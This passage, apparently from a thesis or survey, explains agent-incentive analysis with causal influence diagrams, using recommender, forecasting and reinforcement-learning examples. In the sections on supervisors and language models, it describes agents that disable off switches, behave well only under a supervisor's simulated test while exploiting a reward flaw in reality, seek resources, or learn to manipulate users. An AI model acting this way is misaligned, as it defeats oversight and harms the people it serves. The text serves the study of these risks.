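The test then repeats the deletion step until there is nothing left to delete, because deleting one link can make another useless. Suppose a medical system sees a test result and writes a note, then later sees both the result and the note when it chooses a treatment. The note adds nothing to the result, so we delete its link to the treatment decision. Now the choice of what to write can't affect the patient, so seeing the result has no value for that choice, and we also delete the link from the result to the note.

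Nilsson and Lauritzen proposed this procedure in 2000. They proved that it is sound and that the order of deletion does not affect the final graph. Van Merwijk and colleagues later proved that it is also complete, meaning that if a link from an ordinary variable to a decision survives the deletions, that variable has positive value of information for the decision in at least one model with the graph.

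The coin construction for a single decision is not enough to prove this. Suppose an agent sees how a coin landed before its first decision, and sees both the coin and the effect of the first decision before its second. If the agent only has to report how the coin landed at the end, it can do so with the second decision alone, so it doesn't need to see the coin before the first.

The solution is to give the agent a reason, at the second decision, to pass on what it chose at the first. In one example, two closed boxes, numbered 0 and 1, each contain a random digit, 0 or 1. At the first decision, the agent opens a box. At the second, it sees the coin, the open box's number and the digit inside, then names a box and states the digit in it. The agent gets one point if the digit is correct and another if the named box's number matches the coin.

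If the agent sees the coin before opening a box, it can open the matching one and always score 2. If it doesn't, it will open the wrong box half the time. When that happens, it still does best to name the matching box and guess the digit, which scores 1.5 on average. Its overall average without seeing the coin first is 1.75, so seeing the coin before the first decision raises its average score by 0.25.

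For longer sequences of decisions, van Merwijk and colleagues build a tree of such tasks, in which each later decision has a reason to pass on what it sees. They solve the tree from the last decision back to the first. They also added the test to PyCID.

The test has been applied to a robot that receives orders from a person whose preferences it can't observe. The preferences affect both the orders and the robot's reward, so the test confirms that an order can have value of information for the robot.

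The completeness result does not cover remembering one's own past decisions. A driver who always parks on the third floor of a multi-storey car park can find the car without remembering that day's choice of floor, yet under the graph test, remembering it could still be valuable. An agent can often make a past decision predictable in this way, so the test fails to rule out some useless links. Van Merwijk and colleagues also left response incentives in settings with several decisions to future work.

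### Agents that forget

A recommender that sees only a user's latest click lacks sufficient recall, because earlier clicks contained evidence about the user's opinions. An agent without sufficient recall can use its decisions to send itself messages, which makes its incentives harder to analyse.

Suppose an agent sees the result of a coin flip and chooses heads or tails, then later has to name the result after observing only its first choice. It can always succeed by first choosing the side that came up and then repeating that choice, or by first choosing the other side and then naming the opposite of its choice. The best rule for the second decision therefore depends on the rule for the first, and sufficient recall excludes this dependence.

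Lee and Bareinboim published the strongest known test for such agents in 2020. The test has several conditions, and it is sound, meaning that any observation that meets all of them is immaterial. It can rule out some useless links from past decisions that the deletion test leaves in place. Nobody has shown that it is complete, meaning that an observation can be material whenever it fails at least one condition.

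Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) prove a partial result in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*. It concerns the condition that, once we know the values of the relevant decisions and observations, the rules behind those decisions tell us nothing more about the outcome. If this condition fails for every observation in the graph, then every observation is material in some model with that graph. The proof assumes that each decision can affect the outcome and that each observation carries information about the outcome that the other observations at that decision do not. The result covers the coin example, where earlier tests were inconclusive.

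Proving that an observation can be material requires a model in which the agent can't get the same information another way. Carey and colleagues build one by limiting how much the agent can pass from one decision to the next. In a variant of the two-box example, chance selects which box to open. At an earlier decision, the agent sees the box's number and the digit inside, and can pass on a single digit. At the final decision, it has to name a box and state its contents. If it sees the number of the open box at that point, it can use the single digit to pass on the contents and always succeed. If it doesn't, one digit can't convey both facts, and it can succeed at most 75% of the time. If it could pass on two digits, it would not need to see the number at the final decision.

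Carey and colleagues could not extend the proof to the remaining conditions. In some graphs, the agent can hide information in two other decisions while those decisions still serve their original purposes, and a later decision can recover the information by comparing them. Limiting or scrambling the individual messages does not prevent this. They conclude that a complete test will require new ideas, but leave open that these graphs may instead prove the existing test incomplete. For now, developers can rely on Lee and Bareinboim's test when it rules an observation out, but an observation it doesn't rule out may still be useless in every model with that graph.

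Someone who knows the functions and probabilities can skip the graph test and calculate the best policy with and without the observation. Forgetting complicates this method too. *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams* (2026) notes that one existing solver assumes perfect recall and another can miss the best policy in some diagrams with limited memory. Exact methods exist, but an error in either calculation would give the wrong value of information.

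*What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) studies how much information can be worth, measured as a ratio rather than a difference. It allows for agents so forgetful that they can face the same decision twice without knowing it. In one example, a buyer can't tell a good car from a bad one, and perfect information has a value of 2. The paper leaves open which observations a graph can rule out.

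## Finding what the agent has reason to influence

An agent may respond to a variable that it cannot change. The grade predictor responds to an applicant's high school, but its prediction cannot change which school the applicant attended. The content recommender does change users' opinions through the posts it shows them, and its developers want to know whether it gains anything by changing those opinions.

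### Value of control

One approach is to calculate a variable's *value of control*, which is how much the agent's best attainable expected utility would rise if it could set that variable directly, in addition to making its usual decision. Carey gives the example of a player who scores 1 for guessing which way up an unseen coin has landed. The player scores 0.5 on average by guessing, but would score 1 every time if they could also place the coin, so the coin's value of control is 0.5.

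Formally, a variable $X$ has positive value of control if

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;<\; \max_{\pi,\,g}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_g]$$

Here $g$ is a new function for $X$, with the same inputs as the old one, and $U_g$ is the utility once $g$ has replaced the old function. Because the agent can choose a function and not just a fixed value, control can be valuable for improving the agent's information as well as for raising utility directly. For example, the calorie recommender uses the step count to estimate physical activity. Fixing the step count at 10,000 would make it useless for this. But if the recommender could choose how the step count depends on activity, it would make the tracker perfectly accurate and give better advice.

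We test for value of control on a graph by looking for a directed path from the variable to a utility node in the minimal reduction, which leaves out the useless information links. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2019 that this test is sound and complete for diagrams with one decision. Shachter published an earlier test in 1986 that used paths in the original graph and so ruled out fewer variables. In the grade predictor, for example, the original graph has a path from gender through the predicted grade to accuracy, but the minimal reduction does not, so gender has no value of control.

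The high school does have value of control. With the percentages used earlier, the predictor is right 75% of the time. If every applicant attended the better school, it could predict a good grade for everyone and be right 80% of the time. But the predictor cannot influence which school applicants attend.

### From intervention incentives to instrumental control incentives

In 2019, Everitt and colleagues said that an agent has an "intervention incentive" on any variable with positive value of control. Carey and colleagues objected in 2020 that this definition gives agents incentives they cannot act on. For example, a chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if no move could cause it. The same problem arises with the content recommender. Every variable in its diagram except the decision can have positive value of control, including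 the user's original opinions, which the user held before seeing any posts.

Carey and colleagues wanted a definition that covered only the incentives that shape what an agent does. They called their replacement a "control incentive". *Agent Incentives* renamed it an *instrumental control incentive* and kept value of control as a separate concept.

The new definition comes from the case of a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and has to decide whether to put a lecture online. Putting it online affects the test results through attendance and also directly, perhaps because students can watch the lecture again.

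1. Imagine that the lecturer could set a variable $X$ by magic. This would be worth doing if some value $x$ made the utility $U_x$ higher than $U$. Attendance passes this test, and so does student illness.
2. In reality, the lecturer can change $X$ only through the decision. If the decision were $d$, the variable would be $X_d$. For student illness, $X_d$ equals $X$ whatever the lecturer decides, so the lecturer has no influence over it.
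3. Putting the two together gives $U_{X_d}$. This is the utility if $X$ alone behaved as though the lecturer had chosen $d$, while everything else followed from the actual decision.

If $X$ is attendance and the lecture is actually offline, $U_{X_d}$ is how well students would do if the lecture stayed offline but had the attendance of an online one.

There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there are some observations $o$ that the agent might make, and some alternative decision $d$, for which

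$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid o] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid o]$$

Pearl's name for this difference is a *natural indirect effect* of the decision on utility by way of $X$.

The test is whether the graph has a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. We don't need the minimal reduction here because it removes only arrows into the decision, and a path that starts at the decision can't return to it in a graph without cycles.

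The test is sound because $U_{X_d}$ can differ from $U$ only if the decision affects $X$ and $X$ affects utility. To show that it is complete, Everitt and colleagues build a model for any graph with a path from the decision through $X$ to utility. The decision is 0 or 1, each variable on the path copies the one before it, and utility is the last copy. The only optimal decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If $X$ took the value it would have had under a decision of 0, utility would fall to 0.

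In the recommender's diagram, only the influenced opinions and the clicks pass the test. The developers wanted the agent to have an incentive to influence clicks. Similarly, an agent that plays the video game Pong has an incentive to influence where the ball goes, as playing the game requires.

Other such incentives are more worrying. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would tend to seek survival and resources because these help with almost any goal. Carey treats both as unwanted instrumental control incentives. For instance, an agent's decisions might increase its computing power, which might in turn raise its utility.

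### The recommender in numbers

Suppose political posts polarise every user who sees them, and apolitical posts leave every user neutral. The probability of a click depends on both the post and the user's opinion:

| | Polarised user | Neutral user |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Apolitical posts | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Political posts get 0.6 clicks on average, because everyone who sees them is polarised. Apolitical posts get 0.5, so the optimal policy is to show political posts.

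To test for an instrumental control incentive on opinion, we keep the political posts but set the user's opinion to what it would have been after apolitical posts, which is neutral. A neutral user clicks on political posts with probability 0.4, so expected clicks fall from 0.6 to 0.4. The agent therefore has this incentive, and influencing opinion gains it 0.2 expected clicks.

The table also shows why political posts get more clicks. Neutral users prefer apolitical posts, so switching to political ones would reduce clicks by 0.1 if opinions stayed the same. Polarisation adds 0.2, for a net gain of 0.1. If posts could not change opinions, the recommender would show apolitical ones.

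Yet opinion has no value of control. The recommender already gets 0.6, the highest number in the table. Setting opinions directly would add nothing, because political posts already produce the opinion that gives the recommender its best result. Value of control measures what the agent would gain from more control, whereas the instrumental control incentive measures how much its present influence matters.

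*Agent Incentives* calls the instrumental control incentive a refinement of value of control. This is true of graphs, where any graph that admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ also admits value of control, because a path from the decision through $X$ to utility includes a path from $X$ to utility. But a particular model can have the incentive without the value of control, as the table shows.

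The definition requires only that utility would be different, so an incentive can be present even when the influence lowers the agent's utility. Suppose neutral users clicked on political posts with probability 0.7 instead of 0.4. Political posts would still be optimal, with 0.6 clicks against 0.5, but holding opinion neutral would now raise clicks from 0.6 to 0.7. Polarising users would therefore lose the recommender clicks, but it could not show political posts without polarising them. Under the definition, there is still an instrumental control incentive on opinion, and there is now also a value of control of 0.1. Whether an agent influences something *in order to* gain from it is a question about intention, which needs a separate definition.

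Now suppose that neutral users click on political posts with probability 0.59. Holding opinion neutral would then lower clicks from 0.6 to 0.59. The incentive is still present but is worth only 0.01, and the recommender would choose political posts even if opinions never changed. The graph and the optimal policy are the same as in the original example, and every user still ends up polarised.

Checking one variable at a time can also hide an incentive. Suppose political posts make users both angry and afraid, and either emotion alone is enough to raise clicks. If we hold anger at the level apolitical posts would produce, fear still keeps clicks up, and vice versa. Under the single-variable definition, the agent in this model has no incentive to influence either emotion, even though holding both at those levels would reduce clicks. Carey's thesis extends the definition to sets of variables,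 which covers this case. The graph test is less prone to this error because the graph has a path through each emotion.

### Impact incentives

An agent can also change something that makes no difference to its utility. Suppose users click on political posts with probability 0.6 and on apolitical posts with probability 0.5, whatever their opinions. The diagram then has no arrow from opinion to clicks, so the recommender has no instrumental control incentive on opinion. It still polarises everyone, as a side effect of showing political posts because they get more clicks.

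Carey introduces *impact incentives* to cover such cases. The definition uses a baseline policy, a measure of distance between values of a variable $X$, and a threshold. There is an impact incentive on $X$ if, under every optimal policy, the expected distance between $X$ and the value it would have had under the baseline exceeds the threshold.

For the recommender, suppose the baseline policy shows only apolitical posts, and the distance is 1 if the user's opinion differs between the two policies and 0 otherwise. The optimal policy polarises every user and the baseline polarises none, so the expected distance is 1. This result depends heavily on the baseline. If the developers instead compared the system with an older recommender that also showed political posts, the distance would be 0.

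A graph admits an impact incentive on $X$ if the decision has directed paths, possibly separate ones, to both $X$ and a utility node. Any graph that admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable therefore also admits an impact incentive on it. Both paths are necessary because no policy could change $X$ without a path to it, and if the decision had no path to utility, every policy would be optimal, including the baseline, which has no impact compared with itself.

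An impact incentive exists only if *every* optimal policy has an impact, so it tells us what optimal behaviour requires. If apolitical posts also got 0.6 clicks, one of the optimal policies would match the baseline and there would be no impact incentive. But a recommender could still choose political posts, and it would then polarise its users.

These two incentives can differ greatly in size. When neutral users click on political posts with probability 0.59, the instrumental control incentive is 0.01 clicks, while the expected distance from the baseline is still 1. Developers who object to polarisation itself would learn more from the distance, because the 0.01 measures only the recommender's small gain from causing it.

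### Several decisions

When an agent makes several decisions, its incentives at one decision can depend on what it does at the others. In Carey's example, a combination lock opens at 9–9, and the agent sets one digit at each decision. Its utility is 1 if the lock opens and 0 otherwise. If the agent sets the first digit to 9, there is an instrumental control incentive on the second digit, because that digit determines whether the lock opens. If it sets the first digit to 8, there is no such incentive, because the lock stays shut whatever the second digit is.

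So we have to say which policies we have in mind for the other decisions. Carey distinguishes four possibilities. An incentive at one decision can be present:

- under every policy for the others;
- under every optimal policy;
- under at least one optimal policy;
- under at least one policy of any quality.

Each condition implies the next. In the lock example, the incentive on the second digit is present under every optimal policy but not under every policy. Optimal policies describe a fully trained agent, so someone studying an agent partway through training would need to consider suboptimal ones.

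The single-decision tests can rule out all four versions at once. We pick one decision, treat the others as ordinary variables, and apply the test. If the test finds no incentive, none is present at that decision, whatever policy the agent follows elsewhere. This also works for response incentives and impact incentives.

### Presence and strength

The recommenders with click rates of 0.4 and 0.59 have the same graph, so no test based on the graph can distinguish them. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in *Agent Incentives* that their results do not help compare the strength of incentives, and Carey lists this among the approach's main limitations.

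No one yet knows how often an incentive is present when the graph allows it. Meek showed that variables are dependent in almost every model whose graph allows it, and Carey suggests that a similar argument might work for incentives. But even if it did, an incentive worth 0.01 clicks would count as present, so developers could not use the result to tell which incentives to worry about.

Measuring an incentive requires the functions and probabilities, and ordinary data may not be enough to estimate them. The recommender's logs would show how polarised users react to political posts and how neutral users react to apolitical ones. They would not show how neutral users react to political posts, because those posts polarise everyone who sees them. To find the difference between 0.4 and 0.59, the developers would need an experiment that somehow kept users neutral while showing them political posts.

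### Counterfactuals that experiments cannot settle

Sometimes even that experiment would not be enough. An instrumental control incentive combines two incompatible situations, since the user sees political posts but has the opinion that apolitical posts would have produced. Questions about such combinations are called *cross-world*. In the example so far, apolitical posts leave everyone neutral, so the answer is the rate at which neutral users click on political posts. The question is harder to answer if users differ in how they react to apolitical posts.

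Suppose half of users ("fixed" users) become polarised whatever they see, the other half ("movable" users) become polarised only if they see political posts, and nobody can tell which are which. Experiments still show that, averaged over all users, political posts get 0.6 clicks from polarised users and 0.4 from neutral ones. If we hold each user's opinion at what it would be after apolitical posts, the fixed users are polarised and the movable users are neutral. So we need to know how often fixed users click when polarised and how often movable users click when neutral, but the experiments give only the averages over both groups.

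If both groups click alike, the result is $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.5$. Clicks fall from 0.6 to 0.5, and the incentive is worth 0.1. But the averages fit other possibilities just as well:

- When polarised, fixed users might click 20% of the time and movable users always. When neutral, fixed users might click 80% of the time and movable users never. The result is then $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.1$, and the incentive is worth 0.5.
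- When polarised, fixed users might always click and movable users 20% of the time. When neutral, fixed users might never click and movable users 80% of the time. The result is then $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.9$, and polarisation costs the recommender 0.3 clicks.

We therefore can't tell from the data even whether polarisation helps the recommender. A larger experiment would not help, because we can't observe what a user who saw political posts would have thought after seeing apolitical ones instead. Showing the same user both kinds in turn would not help either, because the first posts may change how the user reacts to the second.

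Thomas Richardson and James Robins argued in 2013 that answering cross-world questions requires assumptions that no experiment could test, even in principle. Carey accepts that this criticism applies to response incentives, instrumental control incentives and impact incentives, because each compares what happened with what would have happened in the same case.

The criticism does not affect conclusions that an incentive is absent. If the graph has no path from the decision through opinion to clicks, there is no incentive, whatever the click rates are, and nobody has to calculate a counterfactual. Graph tests like this are a major focus of Carey's thesis, and he suggests that the cross-world questions in its definitions may matter little for such tests.

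When there is a path, the data can still set limits. Suppose only 10% of users are fixed and the two average click rates are unchanged. The cross-world result must then lie between 0.3 and 0.5, so the incentive is between 0.1 and 0.3 clicks. This is enough to tell the developers that polarisation increases clicks. With half of users fixed, the limits are 0.1 and 0.9, which is too wide to be useful.

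Another option is to make an assumption that yields a single answer. The structural causal influence model already makes one, that its exogenous variables are independent. In this example, that means whatever makes a user fixed or movable has no bearing on how they click, which gives 0.5. More complicated diagrams can need further assumptions. Independence would not be enough, for example, if posts also changed users' moods and mood affected both opinions and clicks.

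Carey also points to 2022 work by Micah Carroll and colleagues on inferring users' hidden opinions from gradual shifts in their behaviour over long periods. Developers can then estimate how users would have clicked if their opinions had not been influenced, though the estimate's accuracy depends on the method's assumptions about how opinions change.

Developers could also change the definition of impact. Carey suggests comparing the distribution of opinions under the trained policy with the distribution under the baseline, using a standard measure called the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. The developers could estimate this by showing each policy's posts to a separate group of users, without knowing what would have happened to any individual. But this version can miss real changes. If a policy polarised half of the users and calmed an equal number who would otherwise have been polarised, the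 distribution would stay the same.

Developers might also get the answers from the agent itself, though this is more speculative. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt argued in 2024 that an agent that does well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned the environment's causal structure. Carey considers whether developers could use that knowledge to measure incentives, and sees several obstacles. Real systems don't cope with every change, so they may lack a full causal model. The theorem also covers only the effects of interventions, so it gives no reason to expect that an agent could answer cross-world questions. And a neural network's knowledge is often spread over thousands or millions of weights, so developers can't easily read it.

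## How the training algorithm changes the incentives

The tests so far assume that training finds an optimal policy for the diagram we drew, but training algorithms don't always do that. Two algorithms can learn different policies in the same environment with the same reward, because their update rules hold different things fixed and add up rewards over different periods. Everitt and colleagues therefore list the choice of learning algorithm, alongside incentives, among the factors that shape an agent's behaviour.

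### When a supervisor overrides the agent

Suppose the recommender's developers hire a moderator, who replaces some of the posts it picks before users see them. The recommender might learn to pick posts that get past the moderator, or it might carry on as if the moderator didn't exist. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) works out what to expect from several common algorithms.

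They start from the *Markov decision process*, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy chooses action $a$ in state $s$. A *modified-action Markov decision process* adds one function:

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

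This is the probability that the agent actually executes action $a$ in state $s$, given its policy. Without interference, it equals $\pi(a \mid s)$. Because it can depend on the whole policy, it can describe a supervisor who first tests the agent elsewhere, or who inspects a neural network's activations before letting the agent act. It also covers accidents such as a damaged motor.

An agent has two ways to avoid modifications that would lower its reward. It can change the state, for instance by disabling its off switch. Langlois and Everitt call a reason to do this an *adversarial state incentive*. Or it can adopt a policy that doesn't trigger the modification, for instance by behaving well whenever the supervisor tests it. They call a reason to do this an *adversarial policy incentive*.

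In the main example, an agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, but 10% of the time it ends up in the one it didn't choose. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward function earns 1 more in either place. When the agent enters reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor makes the agent abort the real task, for a reward of −3.

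| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Intended behaviour | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

The averages follow from the rules of the task. Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times, and every run of a given algorithm ended in the same policy.

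### What each update rule holds fixed

*Q-learning* keeps an estimate $Q(s, a)$ of the total reward that follows action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, it moves the estimate for the executed action towards

$$R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

The second term is the value of the best next action, whether or not the supervisor would let the agent take it. When the supervisor forces an abort, the reward of −3 lowers the estimate for aborting but not the estimate for exploiting. Through random exploration, the agent occasionally passes the test and exploits the flaw in reality, which earns 3. Q-learning therefore estimates the value of choosing reality as $0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 1 = 2.8$, so the agent keeps choosing it even though doing so earns −2.6 on average.

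Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the policy that would be optimal if nobody modified the agent's actions. In effect, it optimises the policy for a diagram with no arrow from the modification rule to the actions, so neither adversarial incentive is present. The proof assumes that the agent keeps executing every action in every state and that it stores a separate estimate for each state-action pair, which a neural network does not do.

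*Sarsa* replaces Q-learning's maximum over next actions with the value of one particular next action, either one drawn from the policy (virtual Sarsa) or the one the agent executed (empirical Sarsa). Virtual Sarsa converges to the same policy as Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa learns that an abort follows when it enters reality, so it chooses the simulation. But it still assumes that the action it is choosing now will be executed unmodified, so it has an adversarial state incentive but no adversarial policy incentive. In some environments no policy satisfies empirical Sarsa's equations, so it cannot converge.

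*Evolution strategies* try variations on the whole policy and move towards those that earn more reward. They make no assumptions about how a policy produces reward, so they also account for the supervisor's test. Both incentives are present, and the search found a policy that behaves well in simulation and exploits the flaw in reality. The search needed far more training data than the other algorithms. Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning's policy is arguably preferable even though it earns the least reward, because it makes the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

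Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample to earlier experimenters' suspicion that the difference lay between *on-policy* algorithms, which learn the value of the policy they are following, and *off-policy* ones, which can learn the value of another policy. It is on-policy but matches Q-learning, which is off-policy.

Ignoring modifications is not always desirable. In one test environment, a supervisor may interrupt the agent unless the agent first disables its off switch. In another, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its actions are random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the off switch but avoided the whisky. Developers could get Q-learning to leave the off switch alone and avoid the whisky by recording the agent's intended actions in the whisky task, so that drunkenness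 counts as part of the environment. This works only when the modification depends on the policy solely through the action it picks in the current state.

A Q-learning agent ignores supervisors but not the rest of its environment, although a badly chosen diagram can suggest otherwise. Carey draws the same Q-learner in two ways. In the first diagram, the decision affects the next state, which affects the reward, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the next state. In the second, the agent is only the part of the program that picks the action with the highest Q-value. Its utility is then $\mathbb{E}[R \mid s, d]$, a function of the current state and the decision, so no path from the decision to the utility runs through the next state, and only an impact incentive remains.

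The program behaves identically in both cases. The recommender's Q-value for political posts is 0.6 because polarised users click on them, so the Q-value already includes the effect of influencing users' opinions. Carey warns that any harmful influence in the second diagram may still be finely tuned to the objective, much as in the actor-critic graph.

### Policy gradients and safety filters

*Policy-gradient* methods, which developers commonly use to train language models, adjust the policy directly to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Langlois and Everitt tested one of them, REINFORCE, in a single small environment and left analysis of it to future work. There were three actions, worth 1, 0 and −1, and the modification favoured whichever actions the policy made least likely. Q-learning always picked the action worth 1 and averaged a reward of −0.46. Evolution strategies gave the action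 worth −1 a probability of 65% and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices about equally between the actions worth 1 and 0 and averaged −0.54. It did not adapt successfully to the modification, and it scored slightly lower than Q-learning.

REINFORCE's update formula is correct only if the recorded action came from the policy. Engineers face the same issue when they train a robot behind a *safety filter*, a program that replaces dangerous actions with safe ones. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) explains that on-policy methods must record the action the agent proposed. The agent then in effect learns in an environment that contains the filter, and may come to depend on it. *FAITH* (2026) records the proposed action when training with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, so that the policy adapts to the filter's interventions. For the critic, which estimates the value of actions,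 *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends using the executed action instead, because otherwise the estimates would attribute outcomes to actions that were never taken.

Whether an agent takes its supervisor into account can therefore depend on what the developers log. But in the simulation example, logging the proposed action would not make a policy-gradient agent a full reward maximiser. The supervisor's test is not a step in the agent's own episode, so no term in the update connects good behaviour in simulation with permission to act in reality. We expect such an agent to retreat to the simulation, like empirical Sarsa.

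### Learners scored on immediate results

A recommender can improve its accuracy by predicting clicks better, or by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study the second possibility in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour. Since the benefit of a more predictable audience comes later, developers might hope to avoid the problem by scoring each recommendation only on its immediate result.

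Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. A present incentive is *hidden* if the learner would not acquire the behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. Otherwise it is *revealed*. They built two "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its algorithm reveals.

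In the first test, the system predicts two random numbers with mean zero and is scored by squared error. Predicting 0 for both minimizes the expected error at the current step. But predicting above 0.5 for one number removes all the randomness from the other at the next step. This adds at least 0.25 to the expected error now and reduces the error later.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous move:

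| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last time | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected last time | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting raises the immediate reward by 0.5 and lowers the reward at the next step by 1. An agent that maximises only its present reward should always defect, so an agent that often cooperates has learned to improve its own future inputs.

Ordinary gradient-based learners passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still updated on its immediate results, and the ranking used only the last step of each interval. Even so, learners often failed both tests when the population was large and the intervals were short.

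In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that has been cooperating gets a reward of 0 on the step the outer loop evaluates, while one that has been defecting gets −0.5. The outer loop therefore tends to copy the cooperators, even though no gradient step rewarded cooperation.

Two further experiments separated the possible causes. In one, the outer loop used REINFORCE to maximise the total reward over each interval, and the agents cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step, so the longer interval was the cause here.

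The other experiment used Q-learning with a discount factor of zero and no outer loop. The agent could not see its previous move but usually repeated it. Most cooperative moves therefore followed cooperation and earned 0, while most defections followed defection and earned −0.5, which could make the two moves look equally good. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent went on cooperating most of the time. The start was contrived, with an invented memory of an unrewarding defection and a forced first state. Without these, the agent always learned to defect.

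The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves the learners between copies of the environment at every step, so that a different learner faces the consequences of each move. This reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary learners, although populations of 10 with one-step intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time. All the Q-learning runs passed.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in similar ones, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training selected the most accurate of 20 recommenders every ten steps. It raised accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. Above about 60% accuracy, it produced more change than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. The simulation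 guaranteed some change under any algorithm, so the results only show how much population-based training added.

Context swapping did not help here. The audiences in the different copies diverged, and Krueger and colleagues suggest that the best recommendations may then differ between copies, which makes the technique unsuitable.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability $p$ that a bank will fail, and nervous depositors react in a way that makes the true probability $0.2 + 0.6p$. The only accurate forecast is 50%, which has an expected squared error of 0.25. If the forecaster publishes 100%, the bank fails with probability 0.8, and the expected error is only 0.2. A forecast of 0% does equally well. Squared error rewards honesty when a forecast has no effect on the outcome, but here the two best-scoring forecasts are both wrong by 20 percentage points.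 *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) explains that such scoring rules give better expected scores when outcomes are more predictable, so a forecaster that can influence events gains by making them more predictable.

Whether training finds these forecasts depends on the algorithm. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) defines the *performative risk* of a model with parameters $\theta$ as its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

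$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}[\ell(z; \theta)]$$

The parameters $\theta$ affect both the loss $\ell$ and the data distribution $D(\theta)$. Ordinary training collects data and then fits the model with the data held fixed, so the gradient ignores the parameters' effect on the distribution. Suppose a forecaster starts by predicting a 100% chance of bank failure, and banks then fail 80% of the time. Training on that data moves the forecast to 80%, the next round moves it to 68%, and further rounds bring it to 50%. A search that compares forecasts by the errors that result from making them would end at 0% or 100%.

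Hudson lists several ways in which the second effect can return without a gradient through the outcome. Population-based training, other training methods that don't use gradients, or market competition may select forecasters that influence events. The model may also have learned to search over possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Or, after training on historical data, it may generalise to exploiting its influence once it has some. This last possibility conflicts with the earlier assumption that the share-price model would keep acting as if its answers had no effect. Knowing the training algorithm isn't enough to tell which is right, because that depends on what the model learned.

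Asking for a separate forecast for each possible response removes one way for the forecaster to influence the outcome but creates another. In an example that Hudson takes from Othman and Sandholm, a manager picks whichever of two projects has the better forecast. The true chances of success are 50% and 25%, and the forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. An honest forecaster expects a score of −0.69. If it gives the first project a 20% chance and reports the second honestly, the manager picks the second, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56.

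### Questions to ask about the algorithm

An analyst can start from the diagram of the whole training process and then adjust it by answering four questions:

1. Over what period does the update add up rewards? An effect that pays off only after that period gives the gradient no direct reason to produce it. The analyst should still check whether the learner can mistake the results of earlier actions for those of its present one, as the Q-learner did.
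2. Does anything outside the update choose between trained systems? This includes population-based training, the tuning of settings, and a company's choice of which version to keep after a live trial. Each such loop needs its own diagram, with its selection measure as the utility.
3. Which actions does the update learn from? The label "on-policy" or "off-policy" is not enough. The analyst needs to know whether the log holds proposed or executed actions, and which next action the update uses to estimate future reward.
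4. What does the gradient pass through? It omits any effect that works by changing data the update holds fixed. A filter can block it too. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) points out that when a filter substitutes a fixed fallback, the executed action no longer depends on the policy, which leaves the agent little to learn from.

### Evidence from language models

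*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisits the suite of test environments that includes the off-switch and whisky tasks, this time with language model agents. No published work seems to compare all these update rules on a single language model under a supervisor who modifies its actions, or to repeat the population-based unit tests on a language model. Most of the other evidence is indirect.

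A short horizon does not prevent manipulation that is rewarded quickly. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. It notes that current methods maximise only short-term outcomes, but it finds that models can still learn to manipulate users whose feedback is easy to game, even if such users are a very small fraction of the total.

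Language models can also change their own inputs. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) cites laboratory evidence that people alter their prompts as they gain experience with a model, and use it less after seeing it make mistakes. A developer who keeps whichever version retains the most users would add an outer loop that could reward such changes.

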